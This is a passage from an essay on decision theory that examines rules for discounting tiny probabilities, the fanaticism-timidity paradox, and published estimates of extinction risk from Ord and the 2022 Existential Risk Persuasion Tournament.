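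A risk can also fall below the threshold when it is divided among many people. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires into the air at a celebration. Suppose the shot gives 100,000 people in the area a few seconds of excitement, and the falling bullet has an even chance of hitting one of them. Each person's risk is 1 in 200,000, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. If each person treats that risk as zero, the shot counts as good for everybody, even though there is an even chance that somebody will be hurt.

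Naive Discounting also goes wrong when one option is plainly better than another. Suppose one button has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of saving a life and another does nothing. The first is better by statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. But Naive Discounting treats the two buttons as equally good because it sets the small chance of saving a life to zero.

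Monton has two answers. He would add a dominance principle to the rule, and he points out that standard expected utility theory has the same problem with events that are possible but have a probability of exactly zero. The second answer doesn't help much with the buttons, since 1 in 10¹⁸ is not zero. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties would make the first button better, but Kosonen shows that this fails once the options are slightly more complicated. The following example has two gambles and a threshold of 0.03, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers readable.

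| Probability of the case | Gamble A pays | Gamble B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.49 | $0 | $0 |

B pays at least as much as A in every case, and $90 more in the second. But the total chance of $100 is below the threshold in both gambles, so the rule excludes that outcome. A is then worth 0.50 × $10 ÷ 0.99, or $5.05, and B is worth 0.49 × $10 ÷ 0.98, or $5.00. The rule therefore ranks A above B, and a tie-breaker would not apply.

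### Cutting off both ends

A better rule ignores extreme outcomes instead of improbable ones. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas described this rule, Tail Discounting, in 2020. A person orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then removes the worst outcomes up to a total probability of t and the best outcomes up to the same total. She then calculates the expected utility of what remains, dividing by 1 − 2t. If two options tie, she compares their ordinary expected utilities.

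With the same two gambles and the same threshold, she removes 0.03 of probability from the top and bottom of each. At the top, A loses its 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of its chance of $10, while B loses its 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of its chance of $10. At the bottom, both lose 0.03 of the chance of getting nothing. Each gamble keeps a 0.48 chance of $10, so both are worth $4.80 ÷ 0.94, or about $5.11. She breaks the tie by ordinary expected value, which is $6.00 for A and $6.90 for B, and correctly chooses B. With the same tie-break, she also chooses the button that might save a life.

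Cutting the century into hours no longer has any effect. The list now contains hundreds of thousands of extinctions instead of one, but they are almost next to each other in the order from worst to best, and their total probability is still 1 in 1,000.

### Why extinction stays in view

In a chapter on the far future, Kosonen argues that a sceptic shouldn't welcome Tail Discounting, because it removes only the best and worst possibilities, and extinction in the near future is probably neither.

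Suppose the chance of extinction this century is one in a billion, and the chance of a future worse than extinction is 10 per cent, perhaps because the suffering of people and animals outweighs everything good in it. All other futures are better than extinction. With Buffon's threshold, a person ignores the worst 0.01 per cent of the possibilities and the best 0.01 per cent. Extinction ranks just above the worst 10 per cent, so it stays in the calculation even though its own probability is 100,000 times smaller than the threshold.

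The argument depends on the chance that the future will be worse than extinction. Kosonen thinks this chance is well above any reasonable threshold, since the value of the world may already be negative if one counts animals. If a confident optimist instead puts it at one in a million, extinction moves to the bottom of his list of outcomes, and Buffon's threshold removes it. But he then has to defend being very confident that the future will be good, which is a strange requirement for dismissing the risk of extinction. The rule does remove the very worst futures if they are improbable enough, which affects the case for worrying about s-risks.

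The rule may exclude futures in which people settle space or live as software. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen replies that the expected number of future people is still large enough without them. Bostrom gave his estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1 per cent chance of being correct, so someone who agrees with him would not have to exclude these futures.

Some discounters will be dissatisfied with a rule that lets them ignore so little. The rule also doesn't always deal with Pascal's mugger. If Pascal already has a reasonable credence in going to heaven, a thousand quadrillion happy days is no longer an extreme outcome for him, and the mugger's offer stays in the calculation. Kosonen therefore describes another version, in which a person lists the differences an act could make, from the greatest loss to the greatest gain, and cuts off both ends of the list. This version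 excludes the mugger's offer, but it may also exclude a donor's tiny chance of preventing extinction, which raises the separate question of whether one person's small influence counts.

### A money pump

Tail Discounting has another serious problem. A money pump is a series of trades that a person's own preferences lead her to accept, but that leaves her where she started with less money. Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back.

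A person who discounts has no such circle in her preferences, but she violates Independence, a principle of standard decision theory. Independence requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she also prefers a 2 per cent chance of the first to a 2 per cent chance of the second when the remaining 98 per cent is the same in both cases. Discounting can reverse that preference because making a gamble less likely can push the probability of one of its outcomes below the threshold.

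This case adapts an example of Kosonen's, with a threshold of 1 per cent and a prize of $100 instead of $1. Anna has a ticket for a draw in which 2 per cent of the balls are black. If the ball drawn is white, she wins $100. If it is black, she tosses a coin, and she wins $100 on heads and loses $1 million on tails.

1. Losing $1 million has a probability of 1 per cent and is the worst outcome, so Anna cuts it off. The ticket is worth $100 to her.
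2. A dealer promises that if the ball is black, he will let her cancel the coin toss and leave with nothing. Anna knows that she would accept, because at that point the chance of losing $1 million would be one half.
3. With the dealer's promise, she therefore has a 98 per cent chance of $100 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. She cuts 1 per cent from each end and gets $100 × 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or $98.98.
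4. The dealer offers to take back his promise for 50 cents. Without it, the ticket is worth $99.50 to her after the fee. That is more than $98.98, so she pays.

Anna could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing to pay and then refusing to cancel the toss. Compared with that plan, she is 50 cents worse off whatever happens, and she has paid to lose her only way out of a bet that no sensible person would take. Her reasoning would be the same if the possible loss were a billion dollars or the extinction of humanity, because she ignored that loss in the first step.

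### How a discounter can reply

Anna might decide in advance not to cancel the toss and then stick to her plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. This saves her 50 cents, but if the ball is black she has to go ahead with a toss that may cost her $1 million, even though she could cancel it. A defender can reply that plans always commit us to things we would not otherwise do. Kosonen thinks no plan can justify going ahead, because we can rewrite the example so that a black ball makes an arbitrarily large loss almost certain. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice in general.

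She might instead judge each offer without thinking about the next one. That protects her from this dealer, but a different series of offers would exploit her. Or she might refuse on principle to pay for anything she could keep for free. Then the dealer needs only to change the odds slightly, so that the ticket she pays for differs from the one she has and the principle no longer applies.

Kosonen argues that Anna's preferences are flawed because they guarantee that she will cancel the toss, whereas someone with different preferences could have kept the free ticket. This is Kosonen's reply to the objection that Anna never really had the ticket, since she was always going to cancel.

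The discounter's best reply, I think the evidence suggests, is to point at the rival theory.

Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs have shown that people who maximise expected utility are also open to money pumps if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. But those pumps use gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, while the dealer needs only a ball and a coin. How much the dealer's pump should worry a discounter depends on her threshold. At Monton's threshold, the dealer would need to use chances of around one in a quadrillion, which nobody will ever be offered, but at Buffon's he could use chances that come up in ordinary life.

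Cibinel (2023) has since argued that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including Tail Discounting, leads either to verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help, because one of the two problems still arises.

### Ignoring what we know to be false

A sceptic might appeal to knowledge instead of a threshold. Pascal knows that the mugger has no magic powers, so he can leave that possibility out and maximise expected utility over the rest. The sceptic may similarly claim to know that humanity will survive the century. This is better than giving extinction a credence of zero, because he can stop knowing it and start to worry if the evidence changes, for example if inspectors find a hidden laboratory.

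But Kosonen shows that this flexibility leads to another money pump. Suppose you have a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers. Another ticket pays a great prize for all seven, and you know that it will not win. If you get five numbers right, you will no longer know this, and you will want to swap your ticket for the other one. Today you regard that swap as a mistake, so you pay someone to prevent it, even though you could have kept your original ticket for free.

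One response rules out the case by holding that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. The approach also assumes that people can know that a lottery ticket will lose, which many philosophers deny. A simpler difficulty with extinction is that the sceptic has to know that humanity will survive, and someone who thinks it might not is unlikely to accept that he does.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

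In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith who wrote about the Pasadena game) proposes that people be allowed, but not required, to ignore abnormal possibilities instead of improbable ones. A possibility is abnormal in his sense if, given a person's evidence, its occurrence would need much more explanation than its absence.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object to the idea of negligible risks, and Smith answers three of their objections. They repeat the complaint about dominance, which he answers by using ordinary expected utility to break ties. They also say that his theory lets people ignore risks that would be easy to deal with, such as early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Smith replies that someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the disease when booking a holiday. If she finds a bite,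 her having the disease would need less explanation, and she may have to consider it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's third objection bears directly on extinction, as they think it clear that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks, however unlikely. Their example is high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith denies that his theory would allow people to ignore the radon merely because high levels are rare. Under his theory, they could ignore it if the materials had passed a thorough test, since a high level would then need explaining. But he rejects the general claim that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks. If Balfour's shopper has to consider the remote chance of the envoy and a resulting nuclear war, that chance could outweigh the distance to each shop and the price of the groceries.

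Smith's test deals well with the mugger and the envoy, but it would let a sceptic about extinction dismiss much less than he wants to. A nuclear war that grew out of a crisis between two nuclear powers would need far less explanation than one that began with a drive to the shops. The test might not exclude even Salotti's giant comets, because a low statistical probability alone does not make an event abnormal, and a comet needs no special explanation for following its orbit.

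### Ignoring numbers that nobody can trust

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* seeks to justify setting small probabilities to zero by appealing to the limits of what people can know. A reader of Kosonen's interview gave an example from childhood. The reader had believed that breaking an atom by accident would set off a nuclear explosion, and without discounting that small probability would have put a lot of effort into not moving. The reader concluded that, because people are bad at assigning very small probabilities, it is a good habit to ignore those below a certain level.

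Setting very small probabilities to zero is hard to fault as a habit for dealing with wild stories. It is less useful for estimates of extinction risk, because they are too uncertain to show which side of the threshold the true risk is on. Grilo's curves for past wars, for example, gave annual risks from zero to 15.7 per cent. Someone who distrusts such numbers has no good reason to act on an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴, or to believe that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000.

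## The view that no probability is too small when the stakes are vast

Some philosophers accept the result that discounters want to avoid, that any sure good, however great, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Philosophers call this view fanaticism, and few people like it at first. Its defenders mostly argue that rejecting it has even less acceptable consequences. If they are right, a sceptic who wants to dismiss extinction as improbable also has to compare its probability with what is at stake.

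### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a story in which God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and she accepts. He then keeps offering further trades, each of which multiplies the happy years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

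| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 50,000 | 10 to the power 50,000 | About 2 in 10²² |

Within an hour, she has made 50,000 trades with the devil. Her chance of living another day is now below 10⁻²¹, and she dies that night. Each trade looked excellent because it multiplied her expected years of life by 9.99, but by making all of them she gave up a certain year of life for almost no chance of a longer one.

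One of three possible responses is that she did well to make all the trades. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. A fanatic thinks that for any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure.

Another response is that she should have refused one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity. On this view, sometimes no increase in a payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability of getting it. More precisely, however strictly we define "slight", there is some payoff x and two probabilities, one slightly lower than the other, such that x with the higher probability is no worse than any finite payoff with the lower one.

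The remaining response is that each ticket was better than the one before, but the last was not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Nobody can avoid all three. If timidity is false, the devil can always raise the payoff enough to make up for a slight loss of probability. He can therefore go from certainty down to any probability he likes in small steps, improving the ticket each time. By transitivity, the last ticket is better than the first, which is what fanatics believe. Shrinking steps can't keep him above some level, such as one in a million, because a probability just above that level is close to one just below it, so he can get past it with another slight step.

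Giving up transitivity exposes a person to money pumps like Gustafsson's. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give it up, but they think it fair to take that option more seriously given the difficulties with the other two.

### What timidity costs

A timid person must also reject some trades besides the devil's. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify it so that, when it works, it has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of saving 999. That looks like a great improvement. She then offers more changes, each of which multiplies the larger number by 10 and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes in all, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original. But a timid person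 may have to say that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number, so he must reject at least one change.

A timid person's choices can also depend on distant events he cannot affect. Suppose he can choose between two projects, B and C, that might create good lives here. Another galaxy may already contain n good lives. Let q be less than a trillionth of p, and let N be a trillion times n.

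| Probability of the case | Good lives in the other galaxy | Lives B creates here | Lives C creates here |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | n | 0 | N |
| q | 0 | n | 0 |
| The rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C seems obviously better than B, because it has over a trillion times B's chance of success and creates a trillion times as many lives when it succeeds. But a timid person must deny this for some values of n, p and q. Across both galaxies, B gives a total of n lives with probability p + q, while C gives a total of n + N with the slightly lower probability p. On the timid view, no increase in the total can make up for the lost probability q. He would have no such reason to deny that C is better if the other galaxy were certain to be empty.

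### Putting a ceiling on value

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that each further good life adds less than the one before. Under expected value theory, such a limit is the only way to avoid fanaticism. Without one, for any probability p, some payoff is more than 1/p times as valuable as the sure thing, so a chance p of getting it has higher expected value.

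A simple formula shows what a ceiling does. Let the value of a universe with n good lives be

v(n) = n ÷ (n + 10¹⁰)

This gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it. In an otherwise empty universe, saving one life is worth about 10⁻¹⁰. A one-in-a-trillion chance of anything is worth less than 10⁻¹², so saving the life is worth more. A sceptic who accepted this formula could turn down Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ in existential risk without setting any probability to zero.

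But suppose other galaxies already hold 10¹⁵ good lives. Then each side of the comparison changes, and by different amounts.

| Good lives elsewhere | Value of saving one life | Value of a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁶ more lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

In the empty universe, saving one life is about 100 times better than the long shot, but with the distant lives, the long shot is about 900 times better. The sceptic would therefore need to know how many happy beings live in other galaxies before deciding whether to ignore a small chance of saving humanity. He might try to leave them out by counting only what he can affect or only the difference he makes, but Beckstead and Thomas note that both approaches face objections.

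A ceiling also leads to extreme caution when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose ten billion happy years bring a life very close to the ceiling, and a fair coin decides whether a player gets those years or one hour of misery. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if she accepts one more second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost nothing to the value of a life near the ceiling, so the view implies that she should refuse, which seems absurd.

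A ceiling on value does not eliminate long shots either. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia believe that their past was as good as their present, but they cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If they are right about the past, the world is already near its maximum value, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds very little. An act that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could then have higher expected value.

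Risk aversion can also lead to timidity, but not easily. Expected utility theorists can describe it with a utility function that levels off, but this brings back the problem with the coin. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead replaces a probability p with a weight r(p), so a chance p of payoff y is worth r(p) × u(y), where u(y) is the payoff's utility. A cautious person gives unlikely good outcomes less weight. But as long as that weight is above zero and utility has no upper limit, a chance of a large enough payoff still outweighs any sure thing.

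### The same choice with suffering

The devil could also offer tickets for suffering. He starts with a guaranteed year of agony, then offers ten years with a probability of 0.999, and so on. Each ticket seems worse than the one before, so by transitivity the final ticket, with a chance below 10⁻²¹ of an almost unimaginably long agony, is worse than the guaranteed year. Someone who accepts this is fanatical about suffering and would choose the guaranteed year to avoid the final ticket. Someone who is timid about suffering will at some point refuse a ticket for far less suffering because that suffering is slightly more probable.

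Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for suffering than for happiness. A ceiling on value has some appeal for happiness, since a person might run out of worthwhile things to do after a million years. But a lower limit on value would imply that further years of misery become less bad because many have gone before, which does not seem true.

Limiting how bad suffering can be would also make people extremely willing to risk terrible outcomes. In a reversed version of the coin example, heads brings ten billion years of misery and tails brings one happy hour. If ten billion years of misery is already close to the worst that a life can be, a person should accept 10⁸⁰ years of misery on heads in exchange for one more happy second on tails. Someone who hopes to dismiss s-risks by setting such a limit would have to accept choices like this.

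### What fanaticism costs

Fanatics have to give up a principle that is very hard to deny, namely that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better gamble.

A fanatic thinks that for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ so good that a one-half chance of it is better than getting x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ so good that a one-quarter chance of it is better than getting x₁ for sure, and so on without end. Combining these chances gives a single gamble, like the St Petersburg game, that pays x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼ and xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. The gamble is at least as good as any one of these chances on its own. It is therefore better than x₀ and better than every prize it could pay.

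Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for this gamble and you have a ticket for a separate draw on the same terms. Whatever his ticket pays, he would rather have your unused ticket than his winnings. By the principle, your ticket should be better than his, yet the two are identical. A fanatic could avoid this contradiction by denying that a gamble is at least as good as another when it always turns out at least as well, but Beckstead and Thomas find that principle even more compelling. The problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory, since the construction uses only the fanatic's own comparisons.

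Fanaticism also leads to an obsession with infinity. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff to any sure finite benefit. An infinite payoff is better still, so he must also prefer the same tiny chance of that. With one further assumption, he should prefer even the slightest increase in that chance to any finite benefit. This revives Pascal's wager without assuming that value is infinite whenever God is involved, because some possibility of infinite value in the physical universe is enough.

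In practice, this might change less than it seems. A civilisation that survives and flourishes is probably best placed to find infinite value if it exists, so an infinity-obsessed donor may still want to prevent extinction. Her reasons would be peculiar, though. Her main reason not to smoke, for example, would be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor one. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were obsessed with it, they would probably spend nearly everything searching for it instead of building a utopia, and might never become certain enough to stop.

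### A small credence in fanaticism

A person who is unsure whether fanaticism is true may still have to be fanatical. Many philosophers think that we should treat doubt about moral theories as we treat doubt about facts, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone does this, and also follows the theories whenever they all agree, she must be fanatical if she gives any credence to a fanatical theory.

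This is because her own utility function becomes a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.99 and caps the value of saving lives at 1,000 units. The other has a weight of 0.01 and assigns one unit to every life saved, without limit. Saving 1,000 lives for sure is worth at most 1,000 units. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving y lives is worth at least 0.01 × 10⁻¹² × y, which exceeds 1,000 once y passes 10¹⁷. Lowering the second theory's weight only raises the number of lives at which the gamble becomes better.

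The result could equally be a reason to reject this way of handling moral doubt. A person might instead follow the theory she finds most credible, or deny that any rules cover such cases. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) treats fanaticism as a problem the approach inherits from expected value theory, and examines whether limits on value or departures from risk neutrality could help.

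### Wilkinson's defence

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and argues for it without assuming expected value theory. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the research succeeds, it could lead to infinitely many blissful lives, but its chance of success may be only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's intuition is against funding the research, but he still thinks it is the better choice.

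He answers the intuition by pointing to how badly people handle small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent risk of catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to distrust our intuitions about small probabilities. But we are also bad at imagining large numbers, and the devil's trades seem attractive only because we think we understand how much better ten times as many years would be.

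Wilkinson also considers Nicholas Smith's argument that people may ignore small probabilities. Smith argues that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so any sensible rule must allow a margin of error. If we may ignore outcomes with probability zero, then we may also ignore those with a probability below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too, which lets us ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

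Monton objects that we live only once, so nobody can take enough long shots for the results to average out. Wilkinson answers that the good of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so some of their long shots will succeed. This answer works for chances of one in a million but is less convincing for one in 10³⁰. If eight billion people each took one such gamble every day for a billion years, the chance that even one of them succeeded would be about three in a billion. Wilkinson's answer would need far more decision-makers at these odds, though he thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many.

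His positive case starts with a version of the devil's trades in which each step lowers the probability of success by one part in a million. He concedes that someone might refuse one of the trades. He then argues that people who reject fanaticism must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences between gambles or change how they rank two gambles when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor. Under the formula v(n), for example, a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one for sure, but if both numbers of lives are multiplied by a trillion, the sure thing is better. A defender of the ceiling can reasonably answer that a ceiling is meant to have this effect.

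Wilkinson puts more weight on a third argument, which adapts an objection by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. This is the same difficulty as with the lives in other galaxies, and defenders of the ceiling have no comparably good answer to it.

Jeffrey Russell found in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind arguments of this kind also conflict with fanaticism. Suppose a St Petersburg game with doubled prizes of 4, 8, 16 and so on produces W good lives. A separate coin toss decides which of two planets, ours or a distant one, gets W lives and which gets two. Each planet then has a one-half chance of 2 lives, a one-quarter chance of 4, and so on, as in the ordinary game. If each planet instead gets half of W, its chances are the same. If we could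 judge each planet's prospects without regard to the other's, the two arrangements would be equally good. But the first always contains W + 2 lives in total, two more than the second.

So distant events sometimes matter to fanatics as well. Fanatics can restrict the principle to gambles with a finite number of outcomes, which removes this contradiction and keeps the argument against timidity, but they then have to explain why the principle doesn't hold for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Russell concludes that all the consistent views are very strange.

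### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to avoid both extremes with a weaker rule. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2, even though it pays nothing on heads. Almost nobody thinks it rational to choose the first ticket. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that a person not choose a dominated option.

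On its own, the rule permits far too much. It lets someone choose a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney's main idea is that the rule permits less once we account for our uncertainty about everything else in the world.

A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or losing one does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a loss. Now suppose that a person cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure what it is. We can then compare the two options by their chances of reaching any given level of total value.

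1. The gamble lifts the world to that level if it saves two lives and the world would otherwise fall short by no more than two.
2. It drops the world below that level if it costs a life and the world would otherwise be less than one life above it.
3. The gamble is as likely to save two lives as to cost one, but the first range is twice as wide as the second. Unless the person thinks the world's value is much more likely to lie in the second range, the gamble raises her chance of reaching the level.
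4. If her uncertainty is spread widely and smoothly enough, this is true at every level. The gamble then dominates doing nothing, and she must take it.

Tarsney calculated how much this requires of someone who is 95 per cent confident that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of 1,000 lives. The calculation covers gambles with an even chance of costing one life and a smaller chance of saving some.

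| Lives the gamble might save | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

With ordinary stakes, stochastic dominance requires almost the same choices as expected value theory. But it requires taking the long shot only if the chance of success is twelve times higher than expected value theory requires, and this gap grows as the chance of success shrinks.

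Tarsney argues that uncertainty about distant galaxies can affect what we ought to do here, odd as that may seem. He imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, who must choose between 100 happy years for sure and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a box will later give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, often in the thousands, the sure option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years. The gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least 100, or at least any other number he might care about, so he no longer has a good reason to refuse it.

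Wilkinson uses a similar effect against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose Methuselah would prefer the sure years no matter what number he knew was in the box. Before the box is opened, he must choose the gamble, even though he knows he would regret it whatever number he saw. Wilkinson's version uses facts about ancient India instead of a box. Tarsney's rule allows Methuselah to have this preference but does not require it.

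### Where Tarsney's line falls

Under Tarsney's rule, some chances are so small that no prize can make a gamble compulsory. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and taking a tiny chance of creating an astronomical number of future lives. For some level of total value, saving the one life raises the probability of reaching that level by roughly one divided by the width of our uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world. Tarsney measures this width by the shortest range that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true value. If the gamble's chance of success is lower than that increase in probability, it cannot dominate saving the one life, however large the prize.

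Tarsney thinks it safe to assume a width of at least a billion lives. The line is then at most about one in a billion, and he expects it to be much lower. The observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies, the whole universe is many times larger, and we know almost nothing about how many conscious beings it contains or how well their lives go.

This helps a sceptic less than it first appears to. If the uncertainty spans a billion lives, he may turn down Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ in existential risk. But if it spans 10²⁵ lives, which takes only ten trillion for each of a trillion galaxies, the line drops to about 10⁻²⁵ and he has to choose the reduction over saving one life. So someone who thinks the universe may be full of life can refuse fewer long shots. The line also rises with the value of the sure option, and is about 1,000 times higher if that option saves 1,000 lives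 instead of one.

Unlike the simplest form of discounting, Tarsney's rule gives the same answer whether extinction counts as one outcome or as 876,600 outcomes, one for each hour in which it could happen. It also requires no fixed threshold. But it rules out foolish choices only when there is the right kind of uncertainty, and Tarsney says little about what happens if the universe is infinite.

Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, rejects the view that we should always prefer some sure good to a tiny chance of a vastly greater one. He argues that this preference conflicts with acyclicity (a ban on preferences that run in a circle), a minimal dominance principle, and the assumption that any outcome could be better or worse. He recommends leaving some of these choices open. A sceptic who refuses a long shot and a donor who takes it could then both be rational, as on Nicholas Smith's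 view.

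## The view that the risks are well above any threshold

Many people who study existential risk consider the dispute between discounters and fanatics irrelevant. The dispute concerns chances like one in a quadrillion, and they think the chance of extinction this century is 1 in 1,000 or more. None of the thresholds that discounters have proposed would let anyone ignore a risk of that size. The risk would also matter if we counted only the eight billion people now alive, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all amounts to eight million expected deaths.

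A sceptic who faces this position has to dispute the estimates, so it matters where they come from.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known figures. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave 1 in 10 to AI, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war and 1 in 1,000,000 to asteroids and comets. He reached these figures by his own judgement after reading the evidence, not by a formula. They cover existential catastrophes that leave people alive as well as extinction.

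Ord's estimate of the total risk is about 1,700 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. His estimate for AI is 1,000 times the threshold, and his estimate for nuclear war is ten times the threshold. His estimate for asteroids is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's 1 in 144,768, so someone who accepts either threshold could ignore asteroids but would still have to take nearly every other risk on his list seriously.

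This comparison treats the whole century as one risk, whereas Buffon's figure was daily. If Ord's 1 in 6 is spread evenly over the 36,525 days of a century, the risk on any one day is about 1 in 200,000, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. Someone who says the risk is well above the threshold therefore needs a reason to judge the century as a whole. A fairly good reason is that measures against extinction, such as better vaccines or arms control, work for years at a time, so they shouldn't be weighed against a daily risk.

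### The tournament of 2022

Ord is only one person, and he might be too pessimistic. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gathered forecasts from 169 people. Eighty were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters. The organisers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

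Participants first made forecasts alone and then argued in teams. They wrote down their reasons, and the organisers paid prizes for persuasive ones. Because nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the years after 2030, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared the superforecasters' figures for each cause with Ord's.

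| Cause | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts in the field, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters' total is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Their figures for AI and nuclear war are also above it, and their figure for engineered pathogens equals it. The natural hazards are below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's.

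Whether the risk exceeds a threshold also depends on the time limit. The superforecasters gave extinction from AI a 0.03 per cent chance by 2050 but only a one in a million chance by 2030, which is below both of the old thresholds. A sceptic who looked only a few years ahead could have cited the 2030 figure in support.

The superforecasters' figures for separate causes add up to about 0.47 per cent, less than half of their figure for the total. They estimated the total separately, and medians need not add up, because the forecaster with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another. Some may also have allowed for causes they weren't asked about.

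The superforecasters and Ord rank the dangers differently, as well as disagreeing about their size. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Both can be cited in support of a high total risk, but each danger makes up a different share of their totals.

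The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24 per cent. Both figures are still above Buffon's threshold. It is unclear how much weight these figures deserve, since nobody has shown that reciprocal scoring identifies people who are right about events decades away. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasting together.

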